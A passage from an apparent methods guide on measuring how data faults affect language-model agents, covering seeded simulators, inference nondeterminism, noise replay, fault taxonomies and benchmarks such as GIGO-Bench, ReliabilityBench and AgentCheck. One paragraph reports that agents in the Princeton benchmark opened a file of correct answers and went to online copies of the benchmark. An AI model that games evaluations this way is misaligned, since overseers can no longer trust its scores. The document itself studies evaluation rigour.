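Klein and colleagues compared their method with a central generator that also reused the same seeds, so any gain comes from keeping the draws aligned. In one example, they simulated a package of care that prevents some deaths from bleeding after childbirth. Their method needed 38 times fewer simulations to estimate the change in maternal deaths equally precisely when the package reached 10% of mothers, and 3 times fewer when it reached 90%. With aligned draws, the package always reduced deaths, as it should, but under the central generator random noise could hide the benefit.

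The gains were largest for small effects over short periods. In a model of HIV prevention, the method cut the number of simulations needed by a factor of 24 when measuring infections averted after 5 years, but by a factor of only 1.4 after 50 years, by which time the intervention had affected most people in the model. Alignment is therefore likely to help most with faults that do modest harm, which are also the hardest to detect. The main drawback is that programmers may have to rebuild an existing simulator and take more care whenever they add a random event to it.

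Some benchmarks for language-model agents have begun to use separate random-number generators for different parts of a simulation. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million, and each part of the simulator has an independent generator. Under the same seed, an agent that keeps paying for market research discovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever it does elsewhere in the business. Separate generators stop draws in one part of the company from changing the random numbers in another, but two runs can still get out of step within a stream if one draws from it more often than the other. The jumps and slots are there to prevent this.

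Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, all with simulator seed 42. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.31 million and went bankrupt in the other two at around day 190. An evaluator who had labelled the successful run "clean" and a bankrupt one "faulted" would have reported a loss of more than $11 million, although nobody had changed the data. Because the seed was the same, the differences must have begun with the agent.

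### The agent's own randomness

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one at random using those probabilities. The simulator's seed does not control that draw, which for a hosted model happens on the provider's servers.

Evaluators often try to remove this randomness by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. The same prompt should then always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

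The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first sum. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Many engineers assumed that the order varied because a graphics chip runs thousands of calculations at once, which finish in an unpredictable order.

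Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that this explanation is mostly wrong. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces the same results. But servers handle requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Batch size varies with the number of other customers, so the agent's reply can depend on how busy the server is. According to a summary of the same title on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different replies.

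Tiny rounding differences matter only when the choice between tokens is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied across several chips, models and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A purchasing agent that is almost certain to write "40" will probably do so every time, but one that is about equally likely to use either of two calculation methods might switch between runs. One different token can then change the rest of the reply.

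Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can fix this, but they need two repairs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes seeding the sampler, which controls the deliberate randomness, from using deterministic, batch-invariant calculations, which control the rounding. A calculation is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result regardless of which other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines with that property, and the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built them into a deterministic mode, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

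This mode is slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 61.5% for the original implementation and about 34% for SGLang's. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one deterministic request to ten ordinary ones cut the server's total output by 56%, compared with adding another ordinary request. Newer methods reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding to control the shape of each batch and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving. A slowdown of a third seems acceptable for an experiment of a few hundred runs, so speed is a weak reason to skip determinism when the evaluator controls the server.

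Servers save time by caching their work on the opening of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse could change the reply even when every request was sent alone, so that batches couldn't vary. In paired runs, the faulted run usually repeats the clean run's prompt up to the point of the fault, so whichever run goes second is more likely to use cached work. An evaluator who always does the clean run first would then build a systematic difference into every pair. Switching off the cache avoids this, and alternating the order of the runs at least keeps the effect from always falling on the faulted run.

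Alternating clean and faulted runs also helps if the model changes during the test. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may replace the model behind a name without telling anyone. If an evaluator did all the clean runs one week and the faulted runs the next, an update in between would look like the effect of the fault.

### Replaying the agent's noise

Even if the model is perfectly repeatable, the evaluator needs a rule for how two runs share the agent's randomness. The faulted prompt differs from the clean one, so the model assigns different probabilities to its tokens, and the rule must specify how the random draws from one run apply to the other.

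Several researchers use the *Gumbel-max* method. For each possible token $v$, the software takes the logarithm of its probability $P_v$, adds a random number $U_v$ from a particular bell-like distribution, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v \left(\log P_v + U_v\right)$$

This method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. All the randomness comes from the numbers $U_v$, which the software can save. To get the counterfactual, the evaluator changes the prompt, has the model calculate new probabilities and adds the saved numbers.

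Suppose an agent in the shop chooses between orders of 40 and 60. It picks 40 with probability 0.7 when it reads the true cost and with probability 0.2 when it reads the stale one.

| Order in the clean run | Order in the faulted run | Fresh noise | Replayed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 14% | 20% |
| 60 | 60 | 24% | 30% |
| 40 | 60 | 56% | 50% |
| 60 | 40 | 6% | 0% |

With fresh noise, the order drops from 60 to 40 in 6% of pairs, even though the stale cost makes 60 more attractive. Replaying the noise rules that out. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the general property counterfactual stability, meaning that the replayed run won't switch to a token unless its odds have improved relative to the original choice. If there were no fault, the orders would still differ in 42% of pairs with fresh noise, but in none with replayed noise.

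In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) applied the method to an agent that configures a mobile network. They kept separate noise for the agent's actions, the network and the agent's final report. In 100 test cases, they changed the user's instruction and predicted what the network would then have done. Their average error for data throughput was 0.15 when they replayed the agent's noise and estimated the network's, and 0.28 when they simply ran the whole system again. However, they defined the true answer as the result of a rerun with the same random seed, so the test favours a method that keeps the noise fixed.

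A replayed run is a counterfactual only under some assumptions. Farzaneh and colleagues state one of them, that the noise doesn't depend on the prompt. This is easy to accept because the software generates the noise without using the prompt, but the Gumbel-max rule itself is harder to justify. Other rules can give the same probabilities for each prompt and still match the two runs differently, as the two columns above do. No experiment on the model's outputs can show which match is true. The rule is a reasonable convention, and evaluators who use it should say so.

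The choice between fresh and replayed noise doesn't affect the mean loss. In the table, the faulted run orders 10 more items on average with either kind of noise, and if demand is 30, the mean loss is 60 in both cases. But the choice does affect the defect rate, which would be 56% with fresh noise and 50% with replayed noise. An ADR therefore depends partly on which kind of noise the evaluator uses, even when the agent's behaviour is the same.

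Replay also has a practical weakness, because the software attaches each set of random numbers to a position in the text, such as the 50th token. If the faulted reply contains an extra word early on, the numbers for the 50th token apply to a different part of the reasoning. The shop's simulator had the same problem with the second van, but a language model has no obvious slots to fix it. Replay is therefore most convincing when the reply is short, such as a single order quantity, and less convincing when an agent writes pages of reasoning before it acts.

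The evaluator also needs access to the sampler, which usually means running an open-weight model. If the original run didn't save its random numbers, the evaluator can use the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) to infer numbers that would have produced the observed text. Many sets of numbers would fit, so this gives a range of plausible counterfactuals instead of the one that would have occurred.

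### Measuring the noise with clean-clean pairs

Most evaluators of hosted models cannot do any of this. They can still run the agent twice on the same clean data with the same simulator seed to see how much it varies. Neither run in such a *clean-clean pair* contains a fault, so the difference between them shows how large a paired loss can arise by chance.

For example, an unsteady agent might be equally likely to order 30 or 50 when it reads the true cost, and equally likely to order 50 or 70 when it reads the stale cost. Its average orders are the same as those of the steady agent, which always orders 40 at the true cost and 60 at the stale cost.

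| | Steady agent | Unsteady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, clean-clean pairs | 0 | 0 |
| ADR, clean-clean pairs | 0% | about 25% |
| Mean loss, faulted pairs | 20 | 20 |
| ADR, faulted pairs | about 52% | about 39% |

The unsteady agent appears to have a material defect in a quarter of its episodes even when the data is clean, which is enough to exceed Besanson's 20% threshold. Half of its clean-clean pairs contain two different orders. One of those orders does worse than the other on nearly any day, and about half the time the worse one is in the run that the evaluator treats as faulted.

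The noise has no effect on the mean because the chance losses and gains cancel out. A threshold counts the losses but ignores the gains, so it counts noise as defects. Subtracting the clean-clean rate from the faulted rate doesn't fix this, because it would leave 14% for the unsteady agent and 52% for the steady one, although the stale cost takes 20 a day from both. An evaluator reporting an ADR for a noisy agent should include the clean-clean rate next to it and use the mean to measure the size of the harm.

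Besanson claims that the same-seed comparison separates the effect of the corruption from the agent's own decision noise. The shared seed can't do this alone, because it fixes the demand but not the model's replies, and Besanson reports no clean-clean pairs. His pilot offers some indirect evidence that the noise was small. If the naive-prompt agent's orders had varied much from run to run, some of its episodes would have shown defects by chance, but none did. The agent with the purchasing policy followed the price closely, which left little room for random variation. The headline ADR of 60% is therefore probably not an artefact of noise, but a few dozen clean-clean pairs would have been enough to settle the question.

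The mean difference across these clean pairs should be close to zero. If it isn't, something other than the data changed between the first run and the second, such as the cache or the model. The spread of the differences measures the agent's noise. If a single clean run has a noise variance of $s_0^2$ at a fixed seed, the difference between two of them has a variance of $2s_0^2$, so half the average squared difference estimates $s_0^2$. The fault may make the agent more erratic, so the evaluator should also repeat some faulted runs to estimate their variance, $s_1^2$.

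With both figures, the evaluator can decide how to spend a fixed number of runs. Suppose there are $n$ seeds, with $k$ clean and $k$ faulted runs on each, and let $V$ be the variance of the fault's true effect from seed to seed. The variance of the estimated mean loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{s_0^2 + s_1^2}{k}\right)$$

Repeating runs on the same seed reduces only the noise term, whereas adding seeds reduces every term. For the same total number of runs, many seeds with one pair each therefore give the most precise mean. Repeats are worth running when the evaluator wants to know the loss in a particular episode, or how much of the spread is due to the agent. In a long simulation like CEO-Bench, where one seed led to both $11 million and bankruptcy, the evaluator can learn very little about an episode from a single pair.

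Even if a deterministic model makes every clean-clean pair identical, a difference between the clean and faulted runs may not be due to the stale cost itself. Changing any character in a prompt can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, even if the character has no bearing on the decision. An evaluator can check for this with a harmless edit, such as a different reference number on the same price record. If that edit changes the order about as much as the stale cost does, the paired loss mostly reflects the agent's sensitivity to small changes in wording.

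## The fault: what is changed, where and for how long

So far, the fault in the shop has been a single wrong number in the feed, a 4 that should be a 6. An evaluator needs a fuller description to repeat the test or compare this fault with another.

| Part of the fault | The stale cost in the shop |
|---|---|
| Field | The unit cost |
| Operator (the kind of change) | Stale: an old value in place of the current one |
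| Size | 2 below the true cost |
| Point of entry | The feed's reply to the agent |
| Onset | Before the agent's first look at the cost |
| Duration | The whole day |
| Rate | Every reply in the faulted run |
| Signal | None, so the fault is silent |

Other operators delete the value, duplicate it, contradict it, put it in the wrong unit or replace it with an outlier.

The size of the fault matters a lot. If the agent reads a cost that is wrong by $e$, its order moves by $10e$ and the shop loses $5e^2$ a day on average. Halving the error from 2 to 1 therefore cuts the daily loss from 20 to 5. A result such as "stale prices cost the shop 20" means little unless the reader also knows how wrong the price was.

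Engineers who inject faults into other systems describe them in a similar way. *IoTRepair* (2020), which deals with connected devices, specifies each fault by its arrival time, length, type and false value. For example, one entry makes a motion sensor report movement from the 1,000th reading onwards. A temporary fault needs a second entry to end it. *ThorFI* (2022), a tool for disturbing data-centre networks, also lets the user set a waiting period before the fault, so that the system can warm up, and another afterwards to show whether it recovers. An evaluator who stops a run as soon as the right price returns can't see whether the agent would have corrected its mistake.

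Clock time is a poor trigger for agents, because an agent may read the price on its second step in one run and on its fourth in another. *SequenceFI* (2026), which tests software made up of many small services, uses events instead. It runs a request without faults, records what happens, and then sets the fault to start only after particular events. For the shop, the condition would be the agent's first request for the unit cost.

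### One bad record or a bad stretch

A fault in a data stream may affect one record or many in a row. *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks* (2019) used both kinds on sensor readings. It corrupted single readings by replacing the value $v$ with $v + fv$, where $f$ ranged from 0.5 to 2 for temperature and from 0.1 to 0.5 for soil moisture. For longer faults, it added random noise to runs of 144 or 360 readings. The single faults affected 1.5% of the data and the long ones 6.5%. To test whether bursts are worse than scattered errors, an evaluator should keep the number of bad values the same in both.

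Five days of stale costs lose the shop 100 on average, whether the days are consecutive or weeks apart, because nothing carries over from one day to the next. The spacing of the days matters when stock or the agent's notes carry over.

A fault can also grow while the corrupted value stays the same. Suppose the supplier raises its cost by 0.1 a day for 20 days, from 4 to 6, while the feed stays stuck at 4. The shop loses about 144 on average over that time, compared with 400 if the cost had jumped to 6 at once. More than half of the 144 is lost in the last five days, so a short test would make the stuck feed look almost harmless.

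### Payload and metadata

Besanson's benchmark, GIGO-Bench, separates the *payload*, the value the agent reads, from the *metadata*, information about that value such as its date, source and version. A price that is 120 days old looks like any other price, and only its date reveals the fault. Besanson calls such a fault metadata-borne, and calls a fault payload-visible if the content alone can reveal it. The name "metadata-borne" is slightly confusing, because the wrong value is in the payload and the metadata is correct.

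GIGO-Bench has eight classes of fault. The examples below are invented to fit the shop.

| Class | Example | Besanson's label |
|---|---|---|
| Stale master data | The feed still gives the cost from before the supplier's increase | Metadata-borne |
| Superseded golden record | The feed supplies version 3 of the supplier's official record, although version 4 has replaced it | Metadata-borne |
| Silent unit change | The field that held the cost per item, 6, now holds the cost per pair, 12 | Metadata-borne |
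| Plausible outlier | A typing error turns the 6 into an 8, which is wrong but not absurd | Metadata-borne |
| Schema drift | The feed renames the cost field or starts sending the number as text | Payload-visible |
| Missing mandatory field | The record arrives without a cost | Payload-visible |
| Cross-source contradiction | The feed gives 4 and the supplier's price list gives 6 | Payload-visible |
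| Duplicate vendor with conflicting terms | The supplier appears twice under slightly different names, at 4 and at 6 | Payload-visible |

Besanson assigned these labels before the experiments, and two of them turned out not to match what a checker could detect.

A unit error can be much larger than the error from a stale price. An agent that reads a cost of 12 for an item that sells for 10 will buy nothing, and the shop loses its whole expected profit of 80. This may partly explain why silent unit changes accounted for 83% of the loss in one of Besanson's experiments. But Besanson had no public data on how common such changes are, so the injector used default settings for this class, and the 83% depends partly on those settings.

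The type of decision matters too. Besanson calculated, without running a language model, how six faults carried in metadata would affect a program that decides which customers qualify for a promotion. Of all faulted episodes, 31% contained a material defect, but the figure was 93% for expired campaigns and missing consent.

In *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrupted only the metadata that determines which stored memories an assistant can see. Unlike Besanson's stale prices, which gave the agent a wrong value, these faults often hid a correct one. In one case, a user asked for the week's to-do list, which had two items. Removing one item's metadata hid that item from the assistant, although it was still in storage. All six models tested answered correctly before the change, incorrectly after it, and correctly again once the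 metadata was restored. In a selected panel of about 300 cases from two memory benchmarks, the share of correct answers fell by 40.5 percentage points on one benchmark.

### Keeping the world the same

A data fault should change what the agent sees, but not the world itself. Suppose an evaluator typed the 4 into the simulator's own price table instead of the feed. The supplier would then really charge 4, so ordering 60 would be correct, and the shop would earn 180 a day on average instead of 80. The paired loss would be −100, but it wouldn't measure the effect of bad data, because the evaluator would have changed the task to one with a lower price.

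The safest approach is to keep the true value in the simulator and corrupt only the copy sent to the agent. Gupta's ReliabilityBench does this with software that sits between the agent and its tools and alters some of the tools' replies. One sample task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris. Flight BA-200 costs 500 and AA-500 costs 300, so the scorer checks that the agent booked AA-500.

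If a fault makes BA-200 appear to cost 250 when the real fare is still 500, an agent that books it fails the task, as it should. The agent would have passed if the evaluator had put the false fare in the flight database and the scorer had looked up the cheapest flight there. Gupta's scorer avoids this problem because the correct flight is set in advance.

The agent's view is harder to separate from the world when a tool drops an order but reports that it went through, because the agent gets a false report and the goods also never arrive. An evaluator can separate the two effects with a third run, in which the order fails and the tool returns an accurate error message. Suppose demand is 30 and the shop earns 60 in the clean run. With the accurate error message, the agent orders again and the shop still earns 60. With the false confirmation, the shop has nothing to sell and earns 0, so the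 false report cost it 60. If the supplier had closed after the first attempt, the agent couldn't have reordered. The shop would then earn 0 in both failed runs, and the whole loss would come from the dropped order.

Gupta's software returns a timeout message instead of calling the tool, so the agent can safely try again. In a live system, a timeout can leave it unclear whether the order went through, because the supplier may have accepted it before the connection failed. If so, an agent that retries would buy 80 items instead of 40 and, with demand at 30, lose 180 instead of earning 60.

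### Signalled and silent faults

A timeout or an error code tells the agent that something went wrong. A silent fault arrives as a well-formed value with no error message. Many robustness tests mix the two, and ReliabilityBench shows why it is worth checking the mixture. Gupta defines three levels of fault:

| Level | Tool calls with a fault | Types of fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | Timeouts 40%, slow replies 30%, empty replies 30% |
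| 0.2 | 17.5% | Timeouts 25%, rate limits 25%, partial replies 20%, schema drift 15%, stale data 15% |
| 0.3 | 27.5% | Timeouts, dropped connections, hard rate limits and partial replies 15% each, schema drift and cascading failures 20% each |

The highest fault level contains no stale data, so a higher level isn't necessarily a harder test of whether an agent can handle a wrong price. Gupta ran only a baseline without faults and the 0.2 level, where stale data affected about 2.6% of tool calls.

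Because the fault rate applies to each call, agents encounter more faults on longer tasks. At 17.5%, an agent has a 32% chance of encountering at least one fault in two calls and a 62% chance in five. Gupta's scheduling tasks took 2.1 calls on average and the travel tasks 5.4, so a larger drop on travel might only reflect more exposure to faults. Besanson fixed the number of corrupted episodes in each condition in two of the main experiments, because 100 episodes at a fault rate of 2% would otherwise contain only about two faults.

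Gupta also tested some types of fault separately, with 80 episodes for each. Agents passed 79 episodes when the only faults were timeouts, 78 with partial replies and 75 with rate limits, compared with 77 under the mixture. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but agents passed only two fewer episodes with them than under the mixture. The benchmark's recovery figures cover only signalled faults, because a reply with missing data doesn't count as a "fault encountered". An agent using ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 such faults. Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reviews its own failures, recovered from 35 of 52.

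Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made a broader comparison at Princeton. They tested 15 models on research tasks for a general assistant and on requests from simulated airline customers. With a probability of 0.2, they injected API faults (failures in the interfaces between programs), authentication faults and tool-calling faults. Their score divides an agent's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them, and caps the result at 1:

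$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with faults}}{\text{accuracy without faults}},\ 1\right)$$

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 8 of the 15 agents score 1.00 and the lowest scores 0.81. The eight include the three least accurate agents, which complete between 17% and 28% of their tasks, so a perfect score means only that faults didn't make the agent measurably worse.

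The cap also makes the scores harder to interpret. If the faults had no effect, about half the agents would do slightly better in the faulted runs by chance, and the cap would give them all 1.00. In Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, 7 of 13 agents score 1.00. Harmless faults would produce about this result, but so could agents that coped with harmful faults. The benchmark has only 26 airline tasks, and one of the seven agents has an accuracy of 32%, so its score depends on about eight solved tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that most models are at or near the ceiling and conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully.

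That conclusion shouldn't be extended to silent faults. Their examples of faults are timeouts, error responses and malformed replies, and their examples of ways to cope are retries and fallbacks. Retrying works when a connection fails, but an agent that requests the price again from a stale feed will get 4 again. The agents in AgentCheck also did worst on faults such as stale and contradictory data.

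Names for faults also differ between benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues count a renamed field as a change in the environment and score it separately, while Gupta and Besanson call it schema drift and count it as a fault.

### Tools that corrupt data on purpose

Database researchers have built tools that add known errors to data, mainly to test data-cleaning programs. BART, which Arocena, Glavic and colleagues introduced in *Messing Up with Bart* (2015), starts with a clean database and a set of rules the data should obey. The user chooses how many errors to add and how many of them should break a rule.

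The paper gives the example of a staff table where each name can belong to only one department. Changing Frank's salary from 1,500 to 3,000 doesn't break this rule, so a cleaning program that relies on it can't detect the change. Changing the name Paul to John creates two Johns in different departments, which the program can detect. But if another error moves the original John into Paul's department, the conflict disappears. Other faults injected together are likely to interact in similar ways, so runs with one fault each are easier to interpret.

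BART also estimates an error's *repairability*, the chance of restoring the original value by picking at random from the values in the conflicting records. If five records for John list his department as Staff, Staff, Sales, Marketing and Marketing, and the true value for one of them is Sales, its repairability is 1 in 5. An evaluator could use a similar measure to grade contradictory prices from easy to hard.

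BART edits values in existing rows, so it can't make a record arrive late. Hasso Plattner Institute's *Two more papers accepted at EDBT 2025* (2025) describes Icewafl, a tool by Schinninger, Panse and colleagues that injects errors into a data stream over time. They use it to test error-detection tools and forecasting methods, and say that earlier tools couldn't create the time-related errors that streams contain. *Generating Reproducible Out-of-Order Data Streams*, by Grulich, Traub and colleagues, presents a generator that takes real data files and delays a chosen share of the records. An evaluator can create a stale price by delaying its update, since the agent keeps reading the old price until the update arrives. The generator also produces the same stream every time, so the evaluator can repeat the same fault with another agent.

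### Checking the run

Before calculating a paired loss, the evaluator should confirm that the fault reached the agent. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared what a model would see before and after each change to the metadata, and found a difference in 96.25% of their 2,080 pairs. In the other 78, the model could not have noticed or acted on the fault. If the shop's agent looked up the cost in only 75 of 100 faulted runs, the average loss would be 15 per fault planted but 20 per fault read. Both averages are useful, as long as the evaluator labels them.

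The evaluator should also confirm that nothing except the fault differed between the two runs. For each experiment, Besanson records the versions of the prompt, sampler and loss definition, along with a hash of the settings, a short code that changes if any setting does. The evaluator can compare the logs of the two runs to check whether the agent received identical inputs before the fault.

Breaking an agent's tools may also have little effect on its accuracy if the agent can copy the answer. When the Princeton researchers audited their software, they found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers to the research tasks, and that some went straight to copies of the benchmark online. Princeton has since removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host copies.

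Finally, both runs in a pair have to finish. In the discarded SARC-DQ pilot, cut-off replies left only 5 usable pairs out of 100. Those 5 may also have been unusual, because long replies are the most likely to get cut off and an agent that doubted the price might have written more.

Besanson's later rule, that at least 80 of 100 episodes must have a score, limits this error but does not eliminate it. If 42% of 80 scored episodes were defects, the rate across all 100 could be from 34% to 54%, depending on how many of the 20 unscored episodes were defects.

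That rule wouldn't have caught the other failure. During a rerun of a later experiment, the account reached its spending cap and the provider stopped answering. The software ignored the errors and saved the run as complete. The failed calls became ordinary-looking zeros, which made this a silent fault in the test itself. In the shop, a false order of zero in the faulted run alone would add a loss of 80 on average, while false zeros in both runs would add none.

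Besanson noticed the problem because the results included a nonsensical recovery ratio, and discarded the run. The software now counts failed calls and pauses until it can resume. Two of the main experiments, including the one that produced the 60% headline figure, ran before this change. Besanson inspected them directly and found them complete.

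## Runs of many steps: replay, divergence and loss carried forward

So far, the shop has thrown away its unsold stock every night, so a mistake on Monday couldn't affect Tuesday. Suppose instead that the shop keeps unsold stock for the next day. Each morning the agent tops the stock up to 40, or to 60 if it reads the stale cost of 4. The feed is wrong on Monday only, and 30 customers come every day.

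| | Clean run | Faulted run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's order | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Monday's sales | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Left over on Monday night | 10 | 30 | |
| Tuesday's order | 30 | 10 | −120 |
| Stock on Tuesday morning, after the order | 40 | 40 | |

The 20 extra items cost the shop 120 on Monday. In the faulted run, the shop buys 20 fewer items on Tuesday, which saves 120, and from then on the two runs are identical. The paired loss over the two days is 0, or 20 if storage costs 1 per item per night.

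Two runs *diverge* at the first step where the agent acts differently, which here is Monday's order. After that, the agent faces a different situation in each run, and comparing the runs step by step becomes misleading. On Tuesday, the agent in the faulted run reads the correct cost and, with 30 items already on the shelf, orders exactly the 10 it needs. Compared with the 30 ordered in the clean run that day, this correct order looks like a serious mistake.

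The difference in final outcome still measures the effect of the fault, provided the random streams stay aligned so that both runs get the same customers each day.

A longer simulation may also need a different purchasing policy. Topping up to 40 was right when leftovers were worthless. Now an item that doesn't sell today costs only 1 to store, and a sale earns 4, so the best level is the one that demand stays below 4/5 of the time. If demand still varied from 0 to 100, that level would be 80, and the stale cost would raise average profit by moving the agent from 40 towards 80. An evaluator who kept the old policy could conclude that bad data helps.

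### Immediate and carried-over loss

The *horizon* is the last step whose costs the evaluator counts. If $c_t(1)$ and $c_t(0)$ are the costs of step $t$ with and without the fault, the paired loss up to horizon $H$ is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left[c_t(1) - c_t(0)\right]$$

For a fault that lasts one step, the *immediate loss* is the difference in cost at that step, and the *carried-over loss* is the sum of the differences at all later steps. In the shop example, with storage included, the immediate loss is 140 and the carried-over loss is −120.

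The effects of a fault are harder to separate when it lasts several steps, because each day's difference from the clean run combines the effect of that day's bad data with effects carried over from earlier days. The evaluator can isolate each day's effect by restoring the clean state after each step. Each morning the simulator resets the shop's stock to its level in the clean run, the agent reads the stale cost and places an order, and the evaluator records that day's loss.

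Here the cost is stale for five days and correct on the sixth. Demand is still 30 a day and storage costs 1 per item.

| Day | Clean order | Faulted order | Loss that day | Total so far | Loss with the clean stock restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 160 | 140 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 180 | 140 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 200 | 140 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 220 | 140 |
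| 6 | 30 | 10 | −120 | 100 | 0 |

The immediate losses add up to 700, but the fault costs the shop only 100, so the carried-over loss is −600. The immediate losses are calculated with the stock reset every night, so the shop buys 20 surplus items five times. In the real faulted run, it buys them once and keeps them. The immediate loss of 140 fairly measures what one stale cost does to a shop that is otherwise in good order, but adding up five of these losses overstates the loss for the week.

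The measured loss also depends on when the evaluator stops. It is 220 after day 5 and 100 after day 6. The simplest remedy is to continue until the runs are in the same state again. If that takes too long, the evaluator can credit the faulted run for its extra stock. The 20 extra items are worth 6 each, or 120 in total, which reduces the loss from 220 to 100. A misleading note in an agent's memory or a customer's lost trust is harder to value.

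Carried-over losses can also grow. Leaving storage aside, suppose the shop starts Monday with 360 in cash and owes 350 in rent that night. In the clean run it spends 240 on stock, takes 300 from customers and ends the day with 420, so it can pay. In the faulted run it spends all 360 on stock, takes 300 and has to close because it can't pay the rent. Each day the evaluator adds to the horizon then increases the paired loss by another day's profit.

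*DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting corrupted memories in language-model agents, makes a similar distinction. It uses "action drift" for a change in the agent's next decision, which may be a different tool, different arguments or a different sequence of calls. It measures the consequences over the rest of the run separately, as "outcome drift", because a changed plan doesn't always affect the result.

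### Comparing traces with a golden run

To find where the harm began, an evaluator has to compare individual steps. Dependability engineers record a trace, a detailed log of the values a program computes, from both the golden run and the faulted run. They treat any difference between the traces as a sign that the fault has spread. This works only if two fault-free runs always produce the same trace.

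Programs with several threads usually don't produce the same trace every time they run on the same input. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others, and the order in which threads take turns can change between runs. In *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs*, Winter, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of four jobs that separate threads add to a queue, which might hold them as 0, 1, 2, 3 in one run and 3, 2, 1, 0 in the next. The program works either way, but a line-by-line comparison of the traces would report an error. In their tests, fault-free traces of the same program on the same input differed in 10% of their lines on average.

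Their alternative uses *likely invariants*, which are conditions that held in every fault-free run observed. One such condition is that job 0 is somewhere in the queue after a thread has added it. The software infers these conditions from several fault-free runs, then injects a fault and checks whether the faulted run breaks any. In all six programs tested, the set of conditions stopped changing within five runs.

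The shop has a useful invariant too. In the clean run, orders vary with the leftover stock, but the shop has 40 items after every order. In the one-day example, the faulted run breaks this invariant on Monday, when the shop has 60 items, and satisfies it on Tuesday. Checking the invariant therefore identifies the day of the fault, whereas comparing the two runs' orders flags both days.

How many faults the method catches depends heavily on the program. Winter and colleagues injected 1,000 faults of each type into each program. At least one invariant broke in 90% to 97% of the faulted runs of Swaptions, which prices financial contracts, but in only 10% to 15% of those of Blackscholes, which prices stock options. Overall, 73% of the faults had no visible effect on the program's output, and the invariants caught these harmless faults most often. A broken invariant shows that a fault has spread,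 but the evaluator still needs the final outcome to know whether the fault did damage.

Winter and colleagues also rebuilt five of the programs to use a single thread, which removes the variation between clean runs. The programs still did the same job, but the faults affected them differently. In two programs, for example, wrong output was much more common with several threads. Evaluators who make an agent deterministic for testing may face a similar problem, because the version they test could respond to faults differently from the one in use.

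Cloud platforms have the same difficulty with messages, which can arrive in a different order each time. In *Fault Injection Analytics*, Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2020) ran the same workload several times without faults and trained a probabilistic model on the sequences of messages. They compared each faulted run with the most similar clean one and used the model to discard differences that were probably normal variation. This could halve the number of false alarms.

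Language-model agents also vary between clean runs, so an evaluator who wants to find the step where a run went wrong should record several clean runs for each task. One clean run per seed is still enough to estimate the mean loss.

### Recording and replaying an agent's tools

*AgentCheck* keeps the two runs in step for as long as it can by reusing the tools' replies:

1. The agent does the task with its real tools. The software stores every reply, along with the tool's name, the arguments of the call and its position in the sequence.
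2. The agent starts the task again. When it repeats a call from the clean run, the software returns the stored reply.
3. At one chosen call, the software alters the stored reply before returning it. This is the fault.
4. Once the agent diverges, its later calls go to the live tools.
5. The software marks the first difference between the runs and applies pass/fail rules to the faulted one. A developer can then add a remedy and run the agent again with exactly the same fault.

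The fourth step appears in the paper's abstract, but the printed algorithm only looks up stored replies. The published scores don't test that step either, because they come from prepared scenarios in which every agent gets the same fixed replies.

A replay is most likely to go wrong in the live stage. In the shop, the agent's requests for the cost and the stock level match those in the clean run, but its order for 60 items has no stored reply, so the software makes that call live. Suppose the agent then checks the stock again to confirm the delivery. The clean run made the same check and stored a reply of 40. The faulted run should now have 60, so the software has to stop using stored replies after the divergence, even for calls that match.

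Live tools can also return the wrong result. If the clean run placed a real order for 40, the faulted run's 60 would be added to it, and the stock check would return 100. *AgentCheck* recommends live comparisons only for tools that can't change anything or that run in an isolated copy of the system. For a task like the shop's, the evaluator needs a simulator that resets to its starting state before the second run.

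Agents' pass rates on the benchmark depended heavily on the kind of fault. The best agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 76 of 80 tests with failed tools or malicious content, but only 29 of 40 with silent data faults. The weakest, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 64 of the 80 and 13 of the 40.

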